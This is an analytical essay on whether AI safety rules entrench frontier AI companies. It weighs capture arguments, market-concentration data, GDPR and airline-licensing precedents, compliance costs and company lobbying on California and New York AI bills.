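AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that matched one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The count shows that journalists often report such behaviour, but it can't show how many laws changed as a result or how often the companies tried and failed.

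The government can also regulate AI companies without a statute. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A company with good contacts in Washington can negotiate like that, but a start-up probably can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach won't work. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, but call them "wholly incomplete". They want a new agency that would enforce safety testing, promote competition and protect people's data, so that a company couldn't satisfy the safety rules while buying up the market.

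### Critics inside the field

Some of the sharpest criticism of the AI safety movement comes from people who share its fears. In 2024 an OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the AI safety community tends to gather power whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors its own people for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep research and model weights from spreading. Any movement does some of this, but he thought AI safety did more because its members focus on results, feel that time is short and concentrate on persuading elites.

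Outsiders can't see motives, so they judge a policy by who gains power from it. The OpenAI employee thought this was sensible, because people often invent good reasons for grabbing power. He thought people who feel responsible for making everything go well are especially likely to try to control others. In his view, outsiders' suspicion leads to a backlash even against people who mean well, and he counted the open-source AI movement as part of that backlash. He expected fights over power to get harder as AI became more valuable and attracted people who are very good at winning them. He recommended working on legitimacy, by informing the public and building checks that stop power from concentrating, and helping competent officials whether or not they already worry about AI.

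The hostility towards Anthropic since 2025 fits his prediction but doesn't prove the mechanism. Sacks is attacking one rich company with an interest in the rules, and he might have done so even if the safety movement had been poor and unknown.

Another group of insiders blames money. Only giant technology companies and large investors can pay for frontier training, and they expect a return. A company that seemed likely to shelve a finished model for the public good would lose its funding to a rival that wouldn't. Every company that stays at the frontier therefore comes to act like one that maximises profit, whatever its founders wanted. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, its main backer, came close to taking over much of its staff and computing power within days, and Altman returned. In this account, nobody at a company has to be dishonest. Executives can block an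 inconvenient policy proposal or deny it funding, and employees with shares and friends at the company learn what not to propose. These critics would treat policy staff at AI companies as lobbyists and send talented people to governments instead. They make an exception for technical safety research, because companies also profit from reliable models.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is the kind of change critics predicted. Its refusal that month to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance is harder to explain as profit-seeking, since the company lost its federal customers as a result. Critics could reply that the refusal pleased other customers, but then it's hard to see what would count as evidence against their argument. A better test is whether a company ever backs a rule that hurts it more than it hurts its competitors.

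*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a newer route to entrenchment. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, and much of the staff's money may go to AI safety. The people who oversee the company could then depend on gifts from the people who work there. METR refuses such gifts, but other groups may not.

### Motives, costs and allies

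Even if Anthropic profits from warnings about AI, the warnings may still be true. Sacks partly accepts this, since he called the worries about superintelligence and job losses legitimate. In May 2025 he objected that there was "simply no evidence" for how far people were taking them. Later events can change that, and the July attack on Hugging Face provided evidence that nobody had when he said it.

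A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. Anthropic decides which of METR's findings to black out, within agreed categories, and only Anthropic knows how much its six-week delay cost. Readers have good reason to discount what it says about either, but much less reason to discount a break-in that the victim disclosed.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to what the company is offering to give up. The November principles would let officials block its models, and the proposed wait before using a new model to help build the next one could hurt the leader more than its rivals, because the leader has the best model to use. An audit that Anthropic already pays for is a much smaller sacrifice. Accepting a cost also doesn't prove good faith. If a law cost a company $50 million a year but kept out a rival that would have taken $500 million of its sales, the company would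 be wise to lobby for it. Companies also resist rules that would hurt them more. For example, OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU's "high risk" class, according to *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on LessWrong.

Critics have the most trouble explaining why people with no AI company to protect ask for the same rules, or stricter ones. On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California, including the sponsors of some of the strictest AI laws in the country, urged the companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Politicians may win votes by saying this, but they don't gain market share. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* also criticized Amodei for asking for too little, when he still wanted to start with transparency rules. By his own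 estimate powerful AI was a year or two away, and California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. The 1,200 or more AI company employees who asked Washington in July to help build the tools for a slowdown are weaker evidence against the critics, because senior executives were among them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and many of the signatories presumably own shares.

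Under Yandle's theory, self-interested companies can have sincere allies, so the presence of such allies doesn't rule out self-interest. It helps to examine the details of a law. Bootleggers benefit from a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays, but not from one that also sends police after illegal sellers, and the Baptists might be happy with either. In AI, the equivalent details include who pays for audits, whether companies stay liable for harm, and whether states may go further than Congress. On state law, Anthropic's November principles suit leading companies less than its October draft did.

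## Would AI development be concentrated anyway?

Critics who say that safety strategies entrench the leading companies assume that those companies would otherwise face more rivals. If the economics of AI leave room for only a few developers whatever governments do, people who bet on a few developers are mostly adapting to concentration. If there is room for a dozen, their bets could help reduce the number.

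### Why there might be room for only a few

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the company with the most customers can spread its training costs most thinly. A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and answering each extra question costs little by comparison. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text. By 2024, spending on computation for frontier training had roughly tripled every year for about 15 years.

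Suppose all developers together earn $30 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $3 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can support ten developers. If training costs triple the next year while earnings only double, each developer needs $9 billion out of a total of $60 billion, so the market can support six. After another year like that, it can support four. If earnings instead triple along with costs, all ten can stay. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

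By one account, competition among AI developers in late 2024 was fierce, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. A company that sells at those prices can't recover what it spent on training, so its investors must be hoping for better profits later. Online platforms went through something similar in the early 2000s. Many companies lost money for years, most gave up, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits, so low prices today don't rule out a monopoly later. The comparison isn't exact, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, whereas a social network is useless without them.

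User data might also favour the leader. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a "data flywheel", in which customers' use of an AI system produces data that improves it and attracts more customers. If this effect is strong enough, it pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra are less worried. They argue that user data isn't the main source of improvement, and that a lagging company can benefit more from extra data if each new batch helps less than the last.

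Customers can also become tied to one model as they gain experience with it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a theoretical market in which a business gets better at adapting the model it already uses, which makes switching less attractive. If that experience carries over to a rival's model, the incumbent has more trouble keeping the customer. Large companies don't seem very locked in so far. In a survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, 78 per cent of chief information officers had OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent had Anthropic's, so at least 22 per cent used both.

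Shortages make it harder for even well-funded companies to enter the market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the AI supply chain from models back to minerals. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Electricity has many more suppliers, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A newcomer may have to wait behind companies that ordered chips and power years earlier.

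The cloud companies that own most of the chips have also invested in the developers that need them. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's investors, and Alphabet and Amazon among Anthropic's. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important role in these deals. Developers can also put pressure on their own customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with the start-ups that build applications on their models. They want a law to stop the three from giving those start-ups worse prices or service.

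The last mechanism is AI that speeds up its own development. A company with a better internal model can build the next one faster, and Korinek and Vipra warn that its lead could keep growing if further progress doesn't become too much harder. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this speedup has begun. But METR measured only one company, and the leader's advantage grows only if its rivals are speeding up less.

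### Spending and use

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Each *s* is one company's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal-sized companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

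eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports the a16z survey of 100 chief information officers at very large companies. They expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent of the market in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. The index for those three is 53² + 18² + 18² = 2,809 + 324 + 324 = 3,457. The remaining 11 per cent would add 121 if one company held it all, and almost nothing if many companies shared it. The index for the whole market is therefore between about 3,460 and 3,580, slightly above the 3,333 of a market split equally among three companies.

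These shares are forecasts and cover only large businesses. Anthropic's share also looks too low. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. If that were 18 per cent of the whole market, developers' combined revenue would exceed $360 billion a year, which seems far too high. Swapping Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares would not change the index, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares.

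Figures on use look quite different. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, had 19 per cent of use. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149, equivalent to nearly nine companies of equal size. The index is much higher when the same use is grouped by country. Chinese models had about 66 per cent and American ones 33 per cent, which gives 66² + 33² = 5,445.

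| Market | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spending by large companies, as forecast in the a16z survey | 2026 | about 3,460 | 2.9 |
| OpenRouter use, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| OpenRouter use, by country | July 2026 | 5,445 | 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

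Companies' shares of spending and use differ partly because their prices differ. If one company processes a million words for $10 and another processes two million for $2, the first has a third of the use but 83 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most buyers. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many people who use ChatGPT directly.

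An older survey falls in between. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic reached 32 per cent, Google 20, Meta 9 and DeepSeek 1. Those shares give an index of about 2,130, equivalent to 4.7 companies of equal size. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about its ranking. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the fall in OpenAI's share, since a16z also found OpenAI losing share to Anthropic and Google.

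### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data miss some chips, and the common unit Epoch uses to compare chips doesn't fully reflect their performance in practice. If the five companies had equal shares, they would add only about 1,000 to the Herfindahl index. Their actual contribution is higher because Google owns more than the others, but a combined share can make ownership seem more concentrated than the index does.

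Companies that own AI chips don't use all of them to build frontier models. Google's chips, for example, serve outside cloud customers as well as its own researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That leaves a lot of hardware that another developer could rent if the owners were willing. But Epoch expects the leading developers to use a much larger share within a few years, because their revenue and funding let them add computing power faster than the world's total grows.

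The few companies with the hardware are still spending heavily. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to a 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for computing power, according to Epoch. A safety strategy that focuses on model developers could leave out the companies best placed to decide which developers can grow.

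### How long the lead lasts

The developer with the best model changes far more often than the owners of the hardware do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Google took the lead in November with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, and OpenAI regained it in December with GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.2. Google led again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, but OpenAI overtook it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7.

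The lead changed four times in about seven months, always between the same two companies. Many of the gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, runs from 150 to 163. Which company led in a given month therefore means little, but the closeness of the scores is evidence that neither had pulled far ahead.

The OECD counted the developers that offered the best model available at some price, a measure that includes developers of cheaper models. That number rose from two to eight over three years, and a model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months. The number of developers making language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

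People who predicted a quick monopoly have had to revise their views. In the September 2023 draft of their paper, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as dominating the market with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4. Two years after its first study, the European think tank cep found that models had become "notably more competitive than we anticipated." It still considered computing power the main bottleneck, and thought Nvidia had become more dominant.

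*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and predicts that several providers will sell AI models at near-commodity prices, in a market more like the electricity grid than a monopoly search engine. But the grid comparison doesn't clearly suggest a future without concentration. In many places, competing power stations send their electricity through wires owned by a single regulated company. A market of cheap, competing models that depend on a few cloud companies would be rather similar.

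### How far open models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. For models released since January 2026, it found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The small increase isn't good evidence that the gap is widening, since each average is based on a limited number of releases.

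The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow while the lag in months stays about the same. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier, so Kimi was at least five months behind. It was also about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly eight points, although Kimi still matched the same older models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also distinguishes between the two measures. It found in June that the open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but scored 51 on another index when the best closed model scored 60.

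The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months on cyber skills in October. Hacking ability is one of the main worries about frontier models, so the cyber gap gives a better idea of how long only closed developers have dangerous abilities. These comparisons only use models that outsiders can test. Companies may have stronger models in-house, in which case the true lag is longer.

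Open models can take business from closed ones without being the best. Cloutier and colleagues argue that by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap with closed models is closing. The leading open models used to come from Meta and now come from China.

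A handful of companies still reach most new abilities first, with a lead of a few months, so a strategy that aims to control who gets there first can cover most cases by focusing on them. If the aim is instead to keep an ability out of circulation, a small number of closed developers can do so for perhaps half a year.

### What would favour each side

Supporters of betting on a few developers can point out that hardware became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025 without a licensing system. Scale, early investment and strong demand explain this better than safety rules do. But American export controls, which many people in AI safety support, also help concentrate hardware by country by keeping many advanced chips out of China, even though no safety regulator decides which American company gets them.

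Evidence that costs were growing faster than revenue would help supporters more. If the number of companies near the frontier fell in countries with few safety rules, or the leading developers' share of computing power rose well above half while demand for AI kept growing, scale would be the likely cause. If open models fell further behind the leading ones on the same tests while open developers kept releasing models at the same rate, that would suggest AI was speeding up the leaders' research more than everyone else's.

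Critics would have a stronger case if newcomers kept reaching the frontier until a licence or audit requirement took effect and then stopped, while training costs and access to chips changed little. Korinek and Vipra note that Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after he founded it, which is some evidence that newcomers can reach the frontier. But Musk had enormous wealth and a social network's data to train on, so xAI's success is only weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

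Economies of scale could also explain why there are only a few developers without explaining why the same ones stay in the lead. In a market with room for four companies, new ones can replace all four over a decade. A rule that protected today's four would prevent this turnover, possibly without changing the Herfindahl index.

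## Do safety rules keep smaller rivals out?

California's law on frontier AI has been in force for eleven months and New York's hasn't started, so AI laws themselves provide little evidence yet. Economists know more about what happened to small companies after governments regulated other industries, including online data and air travel.

### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the European Union. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with €50 million in revenue, the maximum fine is therefore 40 per cent of its annual revenue.

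Websites share visitor data with outside vendors that sell their advertising, count their visitors or host their videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the law changed websites' choice of vendors. They listed the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, and scanned 27,303 of them. Their software opened each home page as a visitor in France would and recorded every vendor that the browser contacted. They ran the scan 14 times between 23 May 2018, just before the deadline, and early December.

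A week after the deadline, the average site used about 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. The Herfindahl index rose from 146 to 171, or about 17 per cent, because sites tended to keep the largest vendors. It would not have changed if every vendor had lost the same share of its sites. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, the index fell slightly, from 46 to 43.

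An index of 171 is equivalent to about 58 vendors of equal size, far from a monopoly, but it combines vendors that do different jobs. The index for vendors that measure audiences was already above 4,100, and it rose by 239 points in a week. American regulators look closely at mergers that raise the index by 100 points.

By December, vendor use and the overall index had returned to their May levels, but advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. European regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they saw little risk of punishment. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year before the law, so websites probably still had slightly fewer vendors than they would have had without it.

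Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group, since websites outside Europe also have to follow the GDPR if they target Europeans, and they had only one scan from before the deadline. They trust their estimates for the first week most, because other trends had little time to affect them. The fall was also sudden, which makes another cause unlikely.

Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without privacy pop-ups, so the increase came from the websites' choices rather than their visitors'. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product or seem legally safer. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might likewise prefer the larger one because it has many audits, even if the law doesn't require the smaller one to have any.

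Most later research also found that the GDPR was harder on small companies. Peukert and colleagues found that most web technology vendors lost market share while Google gained, according to an abstract reprinted by PYMNTS. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews several studies that compare companies or industries the law affected more with those it affected less. In Britain, entry was 12 per cent lower and exit 13 per cent higher in industries that the data regulator pursued more often. The number of venture capital deals in EU technology companies fell by 26 per cent after the deadline. A study of almost 267,000 companies found a 1.9 per cent fall in profit margins in data-heavy sectors, but no clear effect across the whole sample.

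Foreign investors seem to have been especially cautious. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 100,000 deals. They found a 13 per cent fall in American investors' venture funding in the EU, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its four authors had support from the organisation Data Catalyst.

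Yun's *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law had improved privacy modestly while reducing start-up activity and increasing concentration. CNIL, the French data regulator, thinks the costs are smaller than the industry claims. Its *GDPR* (2025) cites a study in which the profits of EU technology companies fell by only 2.1 per cent and their sales didn't fall. CNIL also warns against applying results from online advertising to the whole economy, since advertising depends unusually heavily on personal data.

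CNIL also questions a finding by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, reported by Silicon Continent, that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the market. CNIL thinks this result reflects what Google did in its own app store, which is hard to separate from the effect of the law. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has reason to defend it. On the other side, Amazon sponsored a 2025 study that found that compliance costs had cut small companies' profits, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). Even CNIL accepts that large companies find it easier to comply.

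The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, from Google to a dentist's office, whereas the American frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen developers and mostly do not apply to small ones. The GDPR is therefore good evidence that a broad rule can favour the largest companies, at least for a while, but weaker evidence about the effects of a rule written only for them.

### Two kinds of airline licence

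US airlines once needed government permission to compete, in addition to permission to fly. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of an agency that kept newcomers out, decided which airlines could fly between states. In 1975, a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy found that the Board had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. Mergers meanwhile reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to ten.

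The Board had no control over flights within a single state, so those flights provide a comparison that the GDPR researchers lacked. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco for less than half the regulated fare between Boston and Washington, a trip of similar length. California's good weather and heavy traffic explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Board's control of routes and fares, and dozens of new airlines started flying.

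Those new airlines still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks aircraft, crews and maintenance, but this requirement didn't close the market. The accident rate continued its long decline after 1978, and passengers were willing to fly with companies they had never heard of. Aircraft were improving too, so it's unclear how much certification contributed to the decline. The FAA also made mistakes. A ValuJet aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1996, three years after the airline began flying, killing all 110 people aboard. The FAA grounded the airline for more than three months.

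The Board had to decide whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline, so existing airlines could argue that nobody needed one, whereas the FAA asks whether the applicant can fly safely. Amodei's proposals are closer to the FAA's approach, since officials would judge the danger of each model. But people know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than about what makes an AI model safe, so officials judging "unacceptable risk" have more room to listen to a newcomer's rivals. Congress could reduce the rivals' influence by forbidding the AI agency to consider how many developers the market needs.

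Certifying an airline also costs much less than getting a new airliner design approved, which is the comparison Amodei uses. Airlines show that a safety licence can leave a market open, but an AI licence would do so only if it were cheap and quick enough to get.

### What $5 million does to a small company

Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $5 million a year in staff, audits and legal advice. That is 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. For Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was above $65 billion in August, it would be less than 0.01 per cent. If the first two companies had 15 per cent profit margins before the law, the larger one's profit would fall from $75 million to $70 million and the smaller one's from $7.5 million to $2.5 million.

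For companies that train frontier models, though, $5 million is a small expense, less than 4 per cent of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost. A fixed cost of this size is hardest on companies that sell modest models to a few customers, and frontier laws usually exempt those companies.

Waiting for approval can cost a start-up more than the paperwork does. If it has $30 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month, a three-month wait uses up half its money. An established rival can keep selling its previous model while it waits. California and New York don't make developers wait for approval, but Amodei's November proposals could.

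Official estimates are much lower than $5 million, though they cover different rules. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, a company with €50 million in revenue would spend about 0.8 per cent of it in the first year, including maintenance. These figures are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models. In California, the legislature's fiscal analyses estimate what a bill will cost the state, which is little guide to what companies will pay.

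Surveys of GDPR compliance are another guide to cost. In a 2020 survey cited by Johnson, 74 per cent of small and medium-sized organisations said they had spent more than $100,000 to comply. Five years after enforcement began, the average European privacy budget was €1.1 million. These figures may be high, because the companies that run such surveys often sell compliance services. An American law that requires only a published safety plan and incident reports might cost a frontier developer about as much as a privacy programme. Permanent embedded evaluators would cost more, because the company would have to give them access to its systems and to staff who can answer their questions.

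### What a revenue exemption changes

The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies, as California and New York largely do with a $500 million revenue threshold. Amodei defends both laws on this ground, according to Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). Under this exemption, the company with $50 million in revenue pays nothing, but a company's cost jumps from zero to $5 million when its revenue reaches $500 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, it needs another $25 million in sales to recover that cost, so it makes less profit at $510 million than at $499 million.

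The jump in duties at the threshold gives a company near it a reason to delay a product or sell itself to a larger one. This incentive is weak for a fast-growing AI company. If its sales double every year, they go from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month. A company growing by 5 per cent a year would take a year, and might find it worthwhile to stay below the threshold. Lawmakers could phase in the duties, for example by requiring a published safety plan at $250 million and outside audits at $750 million.

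Start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them, and Frazier thinks lawmakers should look at what AI companies actually experience. A study of another European law, the Digital Markets Act, gives the start-ups some support. The Act imposes duties directly only on the largest technology platforms. In *Unintended effects of Digital Market Act on new entry and investment*, Yang compared 1,034 start-up and investment records from the 27 EU countries between 2020 and 2024, and found that entry and investment fell in the industries the law affects.

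Companies that depend on the big platforms may have expected worse terms, or investors may have expected fewer buyers for their start-ups. But the platforms' main duties began only in March 2024, so Yang had little time to observe their effects, and rising interest rates had already hurt technology investment. An AI law could have similar indirect effects if large customers required every supplier to undergo the audits that the law requires only of the biggest.

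Exemptions also do little for companies that build on other people's open-weight models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers of these models often can't monitor how people use them, and that someone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. No amount of money would let these developers comply with a duty to monitor use or guarantee safeguards. If an agency orders them to restrict a model, they also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

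A revenue exemption protects a small laboratory that releases its own open model, but not a start-up that adapts one of Meta's. Meta's revenue is far above any threshold, so it would have to follow the rules and might stop releasing weights. The column that Claude largely wrote for Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. Such a process would also hurt the many small companies that rely on open models like Meta's. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risks, but that this could change.

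Whether safety rules keep smaller rivals out depends on which duties they impose. An open developer can publish a safety plan, test a model before release and report a theft as easily as a closed one can, so a law that required only these would leave most open releases alone. If a model is so dangerous that it needs monitoring after release, the rule is meant to keep its weights closed, even though that reduces competition.

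### How companies influence the rules

Laws come out of lobbying, so it matters what companies ask for. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with people in the United States. The sample included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, researchers and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The channels they named most often were:

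| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details about models | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Only three interviewees brought up the use of AI rules to affect competition. One thought companies weren't yet trying to protect themselves from rivals because they hadn't made AI profitable. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first explanation is less convincing now that Anthropic and OpenAI have very large sales, but the second still holds for the most advanced models. Most of the interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

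Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which probably affected the counts. The sample wasn't random, and the experts were describing private lobbying that they often couldn't see. They spoke before California's legislature voted on SB 1047 and before any of the current American frontier laws existed. The study is useful for identifying how influence might work, but it can't show how often influence succeeds.

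Small companies lobby too. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would benefit the company. Others have spent money opposing regulation in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. In 2025 it helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, whose other backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's early targets included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

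### What the lobbying record shows

| Bill | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Elon Musk, the founder of xAI; the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress |
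| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time the governor signed it | Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future |
| Illinois SB 315 and federal proposals (2026) | Anthropic backed the Illinois bill and wrote a federal draft; OpenAI proposed outside evaluators who couldn't block a release | David Sacks and some start-up founders, who object to federal approval before release |

The simplest form of capture theory predicts that established companies will support barriers to entry and newcomers will oppose them. The investors who back start-ups did oppose SB 1047, as this predicts, but so did OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had the most to gain from keeping start-ups out. Musk supported the bill even though his company, xAI, was only about a year old.

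A better version of the theory predicts that a company will support a rule that costs it less than it costs its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits, since the company already published most of what the law requires. Karpf criticized Anthropic's proposals on these grounds, and one of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suspected large companies in general of this motive. But a company that sincerely believed in publishing this information would also support the bill. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 could likewise reflect self-interest or a considered view about how to regulate a new technology. It asked for changes limiting the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told the governor that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs.

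OpenAI's record looks like that of a company trying to keep its costs down. It opposed SB 1047, which would have made developers take steps to prevent catastrophes, lobbied against SB 53's milder reporting rules, and accepted the RAISE Act after New York had brought it close to California's law. This fits the fear of most of Wei's interviewees that regulation would be weak. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

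### What would test the claim

The most direct test would be to count the companies that train frontier models for the first time each year, before and after a law takes effect. So few companies enter that this would take several years. If two normally enter each year, and their arrivals are independent, chance alone would produce a year with one entrant or none about 41 per cent of the time. The chance of no more than one entrant in total over three years would be less than 2 per cent. A single year with few entrants after New York's law starts would therefore not show that the law was keeping rivals out, and even several such years could reflect the rising cost of training.

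Comparing countries would be harder than comparing California with Boston in the 1970s. An AI developer that sells worldwide may follow the strictest law everywhere, as many companies did with the GDPR, so a country without an AI law isn't a clean comparison group. Companies just above and below the $500 million threshold would make a better comparison. If the threshold affects companies' decisions, unusually many should stay just below it, more of them should sell themselves to larger companies, and their growth should slow as they approach it.

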